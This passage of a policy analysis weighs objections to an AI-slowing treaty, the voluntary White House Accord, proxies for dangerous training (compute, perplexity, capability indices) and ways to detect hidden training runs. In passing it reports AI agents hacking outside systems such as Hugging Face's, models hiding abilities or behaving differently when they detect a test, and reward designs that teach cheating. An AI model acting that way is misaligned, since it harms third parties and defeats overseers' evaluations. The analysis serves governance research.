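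He applies the same reasoning to embedded evaluators, who lack the legal backing and the threat of heavy fines that give bank supervisors their influence. Karpf adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for one of those jobs, while evaluators who earn as much will probably be paid with money from people invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

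The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, because Enron paid Arthur Andersen large fees and METR takes none from the developers it assesses. But METR's staff may still want to work at Anthropic, and so might a public inspector. Financial regulators often deal with this by making officials wait before they join a firm they supervised, and a treaty could require the same of its inspectors.

The best defence of the companies is that they know things governments don't. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the American government lacks technical expertise and the capacity to regulate AI. An agency that set the pace of development alone might stop a harmless training run or miss a dangerous one. But the companies could supply their knowledge without making the decisions, and Amodei's November outline moves in that direction by letting the government block a run.

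Karpf's argument counts against a treaty only if companies would write its terms. He calls coordination with China a potentially good idea and wants public authorities to hold companies liable for harm. If he is right, a voluntary scheme is worse than a treaty with penalties, because it would leave companies to police themselves.

### Governing uses instead of models

Other critics would let companies train what they like and regulate how people use the resulting systems. Kratsios comes close to this view. According to MeriTalk, he favours regulating AI sector by sector, with, for example, a medical regulator overseeing AI in hospitals and an aviation regulator overseeing AI in aircraft.

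Regulating the uses of AI rather than its training has advantages. The same model can help a doctor and a fraudster, so a rule on training restricts both, while a law against fraud restricts only the fraudster. Regulators who know hospitals can judge a diagnostic tool better than an agency that measures the computation used in training. Many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. Developers would also remain free to experiment without applying for a licence.

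Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulating the uses of AI would affect developers as little as it seems to. A use-based law can impose paperwork on every hospital, bank and employer that adopts AI, which discourages them from buying it and so burdens developers indirectly. They cite the European Union's AI Act and the state bills that followed it as examples. A rule for frontier developers would instead put most of the work on a handful of companies. Ball later joined Kratsios's office, so this criticism did not come from someone hostile to the administration.

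Harm that happens before anyone has used a product, as in the attack on Hugging Face, is a harder problem. Hacking is illegal whoever does it, so a defender of use-based law could say that the courts should handle such cases. A court may soon have to handle one, a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

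A lawsuit can compensate Hugging Face and make OpenAI more careful. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all for one that leaves nobody to sue. Use-based law therefore works well against ordinary misuse but poorly against loss of control, the danger most treaty advocates have in mind.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the company as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. A treaty could do the same, although their paper concerns domestic law.

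### A world body that can stop computers

Kratsios objects to global governance on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that Americans should decide what Americans may build. A related worry is that an international body able to stop computation anywhere could abuse that power. The American government has not made this argument in detail, but MIRI concedes much of it in its draft agreement by admitting that authoritarian governments could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers.

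The proposed agreement would give its technical body powers over chips and research that governments could abuse. The United States and China could approve training runs for their own purposes and refuse everyone else's. A government could report a troublesome university for banned research, or use the register of AI researchers to find its critics. Citizens of a democracy can vote out a national government that does such things, but they don't elect the people who run an international agency.

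Supporters can answer that power over AI will be concentrated even without a treaty, perhaps in the hands of a few company leaders or one state. Governments also don't need a treaty to stop a model. In June 2026 the American government, acting alone, effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by placing them under export controls, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It let them return after the company worked with officials on security.

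This reply shows that a treaty would not be the only threat to freedom, but it could still be a large one. If Washington abuses its power, a developer can still look for customers or chips beyond the reach of American law. It would have no such alternative if a world body did the same.

Drafters could divide the power, letting an international agency inspect and report while only national governments could order a shutdown, subject to their own courts. The agency's authority could also expire unless members renewed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency works partly like this, since it inspects nuclear material but cannot punish a state for diverting it. But each of these limits makes the system slower or weaker. For example, if the agency has to wait for a court in the country it suspects, the training run may finish before inspectors arrive.

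### The voluntary American alternative

The Trump administration prefers national arrangements that companies may join or leave. It presents regulation mainly as an obstacle. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the administration's efforts to remove "onerous regulations" and to protect companies from differing state laws.

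Flexibility is the best argument for voluntary standards. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson says technological change has already "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional AI task force's proposals. A treaty would be harder to amend than a law, because every important member would have to agree to the change. Companies and officials can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting.

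#### The review framework of August 2026

An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to design a framework for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The framework was to define which models qualified and give the government access up to 30 days before the public. The order says the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies reviewed a draft in Washington.

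Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text. There may be good reasons to keep some of it secret, since a list of the exact tests would help a developer train a model to pass them. But secrecy about the definition of a frontier model or the review procedure is harder to justify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

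A review triggered by a planned release also starts too late for internal prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Even if a review found something alarming, a voluntary framework would give officials no new power to stop the release, though the June export controls show that they have other powers.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft had attended the August meeting but did not sign. The accord's name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term the same way.

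The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to adopt internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or entering systems without permission. Outside evaluators are to assess each company, and an independent committee of its board is to review reports on how the controls are working. None of this limits the size of a training run or requires a company to stop one after a bad result.

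The September text gave no dates. In December the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
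| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene the independent board committee |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders will soon know whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies may define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to examine one narrow procedure. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assessments, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Schellman would gain from a rule that required accredited auditors, but her question is fair.

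The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. A signatory that withdrew would face no penalty under the accord, though it might lose some public trust or the administration's goodwill. Existing law could still apply if the company had misled investors or customers about its safety work. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for something stricter. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility.

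The case for self-policing weakened on the day the accord was signed, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people who raised those warnings lacked the authority to make executives listen, and the accord leaves it to those same executives to grant that authority.

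Two organisations with very different views of regulation described the accord on the same day in October. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, in which Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. In *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) stress that the commitments are voluntary and caution that "super intelligence" here means AI broadly. The same issue covers Team Human, a new movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

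Londono's approval makes sense if the aim is a common standard that companies can improve as they learn. Such a standard may also help a later treaty, because auditors will have had practice and governments will have seen which checks are useful. But as a substitute for a treaty, the accord lacks the most important part, which is assurance to a company's rivals, at home or abroad, that it will keep its promises when keeping them would hurt its business.

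### Objections that better drafting could meet

Drafters could meet much of the charge of regulatory capture by publishing the text while it was still open to change, setting duties by a company's size, and paying inspectors from public funds. They could answer Karpf by leaving decisions about the pace to governments, and could satisfy many defenders of use-based law by exempting specialised systems and leaving ordinary misuse to national regulators. But even with better drafting, a halt would protect companies that already have the best models. To address this, governments might have to tax the extra profits or make the companies license those models to others.

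Any treaty meant to slow AI developers would also delay the benefits of their work, however it is worded. Supporters have to show that the treaty would reduce the danger enough to justify the delay, and a fixed end date only limits how much delay they have to justify. This objection barely applies to a treaty that gives outside scientists access without restricting the pace of development. Someone who opposes a halt because sick people can't wait for new treatments could consistently support inspection.

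Courts, expiry dates and divided powers would reduce the danger of abuse but not eliminate it. Any treaty that can stop a determined cheat must give someone the power to do so, and they might misuse it. If the agency lacks that power, enforcement falls to the strongest members, who are also best able to abuse it.

A government that rejects outside authority on principle will refuse even a harmless treaty. Kratsios objects on this principle when he appeals to sovereignty, and only a change of mind in the US government could overcome his objection. Countries without frontier developers can use sovereignty to argue for a treaty, because without one they have no say over a danger that could reach them from abroad.

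## What a limit on dangerous training should measure

Governments that wanted a treaty would have to agree on which training runs it covers. They fear particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or building better AI without human help, but nobody can test a model for these before it is trained. Every proposal therefore relies on a proxy for danger. Ideally, developers could measure the proxy before any harm occurred but could not easily game it, and rival states could check it. No proposed proxy meets all three criteria well.

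### Counting the compute in a training run

Compute is the usual measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The number of operations depends almost entirely on the size of the network and the amount of text it is trained on, both of which the developer chooses in advance. For each token, the network performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and about four more per weight to work out how to correct the weights. This gives the usual rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations.

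The measured size of a training run can depend heavily on how compute is defined. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that exceeded MIRI's proposed ceiling, has 671 billion weights, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or 3.3 × 10^24, FLOP. An inspector who counted all the weights would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times too much.

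A treaty would also have to specify how to count operations of different precision, since chips can do less precise arithmetic faster. Scher and colleagues would use the higher of two counts, the raw number of operations or the number converted to a standard 16-bit format, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. The model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose it generates ten answers to each problem and the developer trains it only on the best one. Generating the answers then takes about 20 operations per weight for every 6 used in training, so a rule that counted only the training step would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

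### What existing thresholds do

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An earlier executive order by President Biden used the same figure to decide which developers had to report their safety test results (*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 2025).

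These laws attach duties to large runs but do not ban them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds are always imperfect, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold divides developers into two groups. If a threshold catches a harmless model, its developer has some unnecessary paperwork under these laws, but a ban would prevent the model from being built. A treaty that prohibits training therefore needs a more accurate measure of danger than current laws do.

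### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap on compute becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

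C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of using more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of models that differed in size but not in method. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

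Suppose a treaty caps training at one hundredth of the compute that would produce a dangerous model today. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 6^t times as much compute at the start. A run at the cap can therefore produce a dangerous model once 6^t = 100, which happens at t = ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years.

Limits on research would lengthen this period by slowing algorithmic progress. In the table, halving the pace means that two years of research produce as much progress as one year did before.

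| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the margin is gone | If research limits halve the pace | If they cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 | 42 |
| 4-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 33 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 9-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 21 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates that put algorithmic progress at three- to fourfold a year. The ninefold figure is a second estimate by Ho and colleagues, who looked at the models with the best algorithms for their size rather than the most capable ones. It may suit a treaty better, since a developer under a cap would have strong reason to use the most efficient methods.

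All these figures are very uncertain. The three Llama families on their own give rates from 1 to 50, mainly because their values of k differ. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. It measures performance on benchmarks, and a dangerous ability might appear earlier or later than general performance suggests. The starting margin is also not known to be 100. At the sixfold rate, each factor of ten in the margin adds about 1.3 years.

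The last two columns are more optimistic than the rest of the table because they assume that progress slows in proportion to research. Progress might slow less than that, since developers could still adopt published ideas they had not yet used, and a small secret group might concentrate on the most promising ones. If AI doubled the speed at which algorithms improve, the margin of 100 would last only 1.3 years.

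Governments could instead lower the cap every year to keep the same margin. A cap that started at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 5 × 10^21 after three years, half the level at which MIRI's agreement now begins to monitor training. Barnett warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

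### Kaplan's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic published its first detailed evidence about the training compute of its own models. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, wrote that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

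Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need a great deal of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore use enormous amounts of compute while each of its models stays below a threshold.

Readers disagreed about what this means for a treaty. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training and calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored chips will become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP is far beyond a small hidden cluster, since the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unregistered would need about 200 years to complete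 it.

Both are right, but about different thresholds. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a threshold of 10^26, which would miss most of the models that one leading developer released this year. MIRI's ceiling is a hundred times lower and would probably still have stopped many of them. Anthropic has been asking since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to 机器之心. On the sixfold estimate, that would make up for only about 1.3 years of the threshold's decline in effectiveness.

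### Abilities that training compute misses

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). MIRI's draft tries to address this by setting a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. But 10^23 is 1% of 10^25, so developers could typically fine-tune any model pre-trained with up to 10^25 FLOP without breaking the limit. They could also do so repeatedly, unless a treaty counted all of a model's training together.

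Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, creates a larger gap. The weaker model gains abilities from the stronger model's training, but the compute used for that training does not count toward its total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation for a related reason, so a developer with a strong model to copy may do better under a cap than their estimate implies. A treaty could require developers to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but a foreign inspector would struggle to find out which model had generated the training data. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because the student seldom surpasses its teacher in all areas. It is therefore a greater threat to a treaty meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading than to one meant to prevent a model stronger than any in existence.

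A finished model can also do better if it runs for longer, for example by reasoning through many steps or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best answer. This doesn't change its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the compute thresholds in existing laws and finds that none of these laws attaches a duty to inference. Barnett sees some hope, because a model that needed a lot of inference to become dangerous might have to run on a large cluster that inspectors were already watching.

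### Six ways to draw the line

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair, but the alternatives have to meet the same three tests.

| Measure | When a developer can know it | How a developer could game it | What a rival would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
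| Training compute | Before the run | Distil a stronger model or divide the run into parts | The number of chips and a record of their use |
| Capability tests | Partway through training | Test badly or train the model to hide abilities | The model itself |
| Perplexity | After pre-training, with a forecast earlier | Make the model worse at predicting text but not at its work | A supervised test of the base model |
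| Index of general capability | After post-training | Submit a weaker version | The finished model, and proof that it is the one in use |
| Share of AI research done by AI | At any time | Have people approve work that they did not do | Internal records and interviews |
| Size of the company | Before any run | Move work to a partner or a state laboratory | Audited accounts |

#### Capability tests

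Testing a model for dangers is the closest measure of what governments care about. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. For these reasons, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the main trigger for a pause.

Good tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. A treaty would need new tests throughout its life, and the parties could disagree about each one.

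#### OpenAI's use of perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is typically one half, the log-perplexity is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

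In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed log-perplexity as a measure that developers could share. It summarises broad ability in a single number and does not reach a maximum score as ordinary tests do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model is less likely to act on its own. On text from OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November.

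Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between about 0.70 and 0.68, but admits he doesn't know what they will be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures and finds that log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, so a limit at 0.70 would start to matter almost immediately. However, the trend is based on few models, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it comes from the way OpenAI took the measurements (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

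Perplexity is easier to game than compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that perplexity is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, partly because customers do not pay for low perplexity. A developer could therefore change the last phase of pre-training to raise its model's perplexity and lose almost nothing.

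Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns during reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan still worries that such a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models misbehaved less in automated tests. The average misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the weakest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2. But Kaplan acknowledges that Fable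 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. A stronger base model can also do more without writing its reasoning down, which makes it harder to monitor.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would seem closer to the limit than an equally good OpenAI one. Inspectors could largely solve this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts. They could bring fresh texts, run the base model on the developer's own machines and leave with a single number, so a rival state would learn little about how the model works. It would be harder to prove that the developer went on to use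 the same base model that the inspectors tested.

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite these flaws, but they warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms during the pause without using them. If developers later relaxed the limit, or if one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. A cap on compute has the same weakness. They would prefer to limit research on pre-training algorithms as well.

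#### Anthropic's combination of measures

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add an index of general capability after post-training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index builds on the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. On that scale, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, much as a chess player's expected result depends on the gap in ratings. Researchers can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

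Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's version of the index, and its strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November. The index reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, which perplexity misses. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that the index is also harder to game, because a developer could lower its score only by making its product worse or by lying. This argument is persuasive for a model on sale, but a company has no customers for a secret internal model and could show inspectors a weakened copy. Kaplan therefore wants embedded evaluators to do the testing.

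A general index could also miss a model that has middling scores overall but is unusually good at designing a virus. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at programming than the index predicted, and worse with images. Governments would therefore need separate tests for the dangers they fear most.

#### The share of AI research done by AI

If governments mainly fear recursive self-improvement, they could try to measure it directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures could reveal a problem that a cap on single training runs would miss, such as thousands of small experiments that AI agents design and carry out.

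But they are very hard to interpret. When METR examined Anthropic's research in October with unusually broad access, much of the evidence it considered most informative had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people still chose every experiment. A treaty that allowed AI to do at most half of the research would have to specify how to measure that share, and a company could comply by having its staff approve proposals they barely read. A rival state would find AI's share of the research harder to check than anything else in the table.

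A more tangible option is to limit compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable, including in experiments. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let a company relabel capability research as something else. Such a limit would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training runs that use them. But inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, not just how many there were.

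#### The size of the company

A rule based on a company's size would not require measuring its models. The research-spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover Anthropic even if every Claude model stayed below 10^26 FLOP. It would apply before the company trained anything, and accountants already know how to check spending. California's SB 53 considers both training compute and company size, placing heavier duties on frontier developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The law counts affiliates' revenue too, so a company cannot avoid these duties by splitting itself up.

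A developer's size shows whether it has the means to build a dangerous model, but not whether a particular training run will produce one. Size makes sense as a trigger for security rules, record-keeping and visits by evaluators. It would be a crude basis for a ban, because it would stop a large company's harmless work and ignore a small company that had distilled a powerful model. A treaty would also have to cover military laboratories, which have no revenue and whose budgets rival states cannot audit.

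### Combining compute with capability tests

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* finds that some support thresholds if governments design them well, some want to avoid them, and others would use compute only alongside a measure closer to the actual risk. The paper suggests that hybrid rules might work better than either measure alone.

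Compute and capability tests complement each other because they have different weaknesses. Governments can know how much compute a run will use before it starts and check the amount by inspecting chips, but compute is a poor guide to what the model will do. Tests are a better guide, but nobody has the resources to test every model carefully. A hybrid rule uses compute to decide which models auditors examine, and the test results to decide what happens next. *Beyond Training* calls compute a useful "pre-screen", and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty works the same way. Even MIRI's agreement uses this approach below its compute ceiling. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, its technical body can demand copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

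Tests can also show when the compute trigger needs to change, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses them for this purpose. Each year, safety institutes could test the best new models of a given size. If they found that a run of 10^24 FLOP now achieved what had needed 6 × 10^24 a year earlier, they would lower the trigger by a factor of six. The treaty would then rely on measured progress rather than an estimate that could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

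A falling trigger would rapidly increase the number of developers to audit. If it started at the European level of 10^25 FLOP and fell sixfold a year, it would reach about 5 × 10^22 after three years. Sixteen H100s could complete such a run in about a month, so auditors would have to deal with universities and small firms as well as frontier developers. If the institutes lowered the trigger more slowly to spare the smaller developers, some models would go unaudited despite being as capable as models that once required an audit.

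## Whether a hidden training run could be detected

A limit that falls every year becomes easier to break in secret, because a smaller run needs fewer chips. Before signing a treaty, a government will want to know whether a rival could train above the limit without anyone noticing.

Inspectors would have to find any AI chips that a state had not declared and check that the declared chips were being used as their operators said. A state that wanted to cheat could use a hidden site, divide a run among many small sites, or misdescribe its work at a site the inspectors already knew about. As Baker and colleagues point out, it would choose the route least likely to be discovered, so a system of checks is only about as effective as its weakest part.

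Three long reports, all public by July 2025, cover most of the proposed methods. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, estimate how soon dozens of methods could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by an Oxford-led group of Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which agreements states could verify. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

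All three reports expect verification to become feasible, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they share some authors. Aaron Scher helped write the Oxford-led report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

### How many chips a secret run needs

If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, a cluster of 1,000 would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the ceiling and about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's agreement begins to require approval. MIRI's own estimates for 16 chips, two years and 7.3 days, are shorter because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

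The same calculation shows which clusters a treaty would have to make owners declare. Dividing the limit by the work one chip does in a given time gives the number of chips that could break the limit in that time.

| Limit on a training run | Chips that reach it in a month | Chips that reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 790 |
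| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 7,900 |

To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP that took a year or less, a treaty would have to cover every cluster of 80 chips or more. MIRI's figure of 16 chips is lower, which leaves some margin in case owners combine several small clusters. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could ignore single clusters of fewer than about 8,000 chips. Inspectors could not use any register of clusters to enforce a duty to report every run above 10^22 FLOP, because one chip could finish such a run in less than ten months.

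Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make cheating many times harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A project that could have used 1,600 chips would take 100 times as long on 16. The 16-chip threshold therefore meets their aim for any project that would otherwise use at least 1,600 chips, as long as the owner cannot secretly combine clusters.

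Newer chips weaken any rule that counts chips. If a new chip did five times the useful work of an H100, 16 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year and 10^22 in less than four days. MIRI's agreement avoids this problem by defining a cluster by its computing power, so the owner of four such chips would have to register them. Other proposals set the threshold in operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two that would begin to regulate clusters at 10^17 and 10^18, which equal 250 and 2,500 H100s at the useful speed assumed above. Both definitions account for faster chips, but inspectors would still have to look for clusters of fewer and fewer chips.

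### Finding undeclared chips

#### Records of production and sale

New chips are the easiest to track. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Inspectors at these plants could give each chip an identity and record its packaging, shipping and installation, so that a missing chip would be noticed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of owners and locations in less than a year if they had the political will. A secret factory could make unregistered chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten think building one is infeasible for now because chip factories are so large and complex.

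The register would not automatically include the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million may not. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house just 15% of all the chips, though it was looking only for large sites and had no power to demand records.

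Governments with that power would do better, but they would need near-perfect records. The world has about 20 million frontier chips, so a register that covered 99.9% of them would still miss 20,000. That is enough for 20 clusters of 1,000 chips, each of which could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Working together, those 20,000 chips would take almost five months to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for old ones only once, when the treaty began. That supports Barnett's advice to start tracking chips now, since every chip sold untracked makes that search harder.

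Chips could also help report their location. A server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the time the reply takes to arrive limits how far the chip can be from the server. Several servers together can estimate its rough position. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years to introduce, mainly because a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Even then, the method could not locate a chip that was not connected to the network.

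#### Satellite images and electricity use

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

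Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody was trying to hide them. They base this figure on one open study, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously suggest that a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than either report could examine.

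Electricity records could also miss a hidden training run. A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, but millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100. Inspectors would also need the local power company's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

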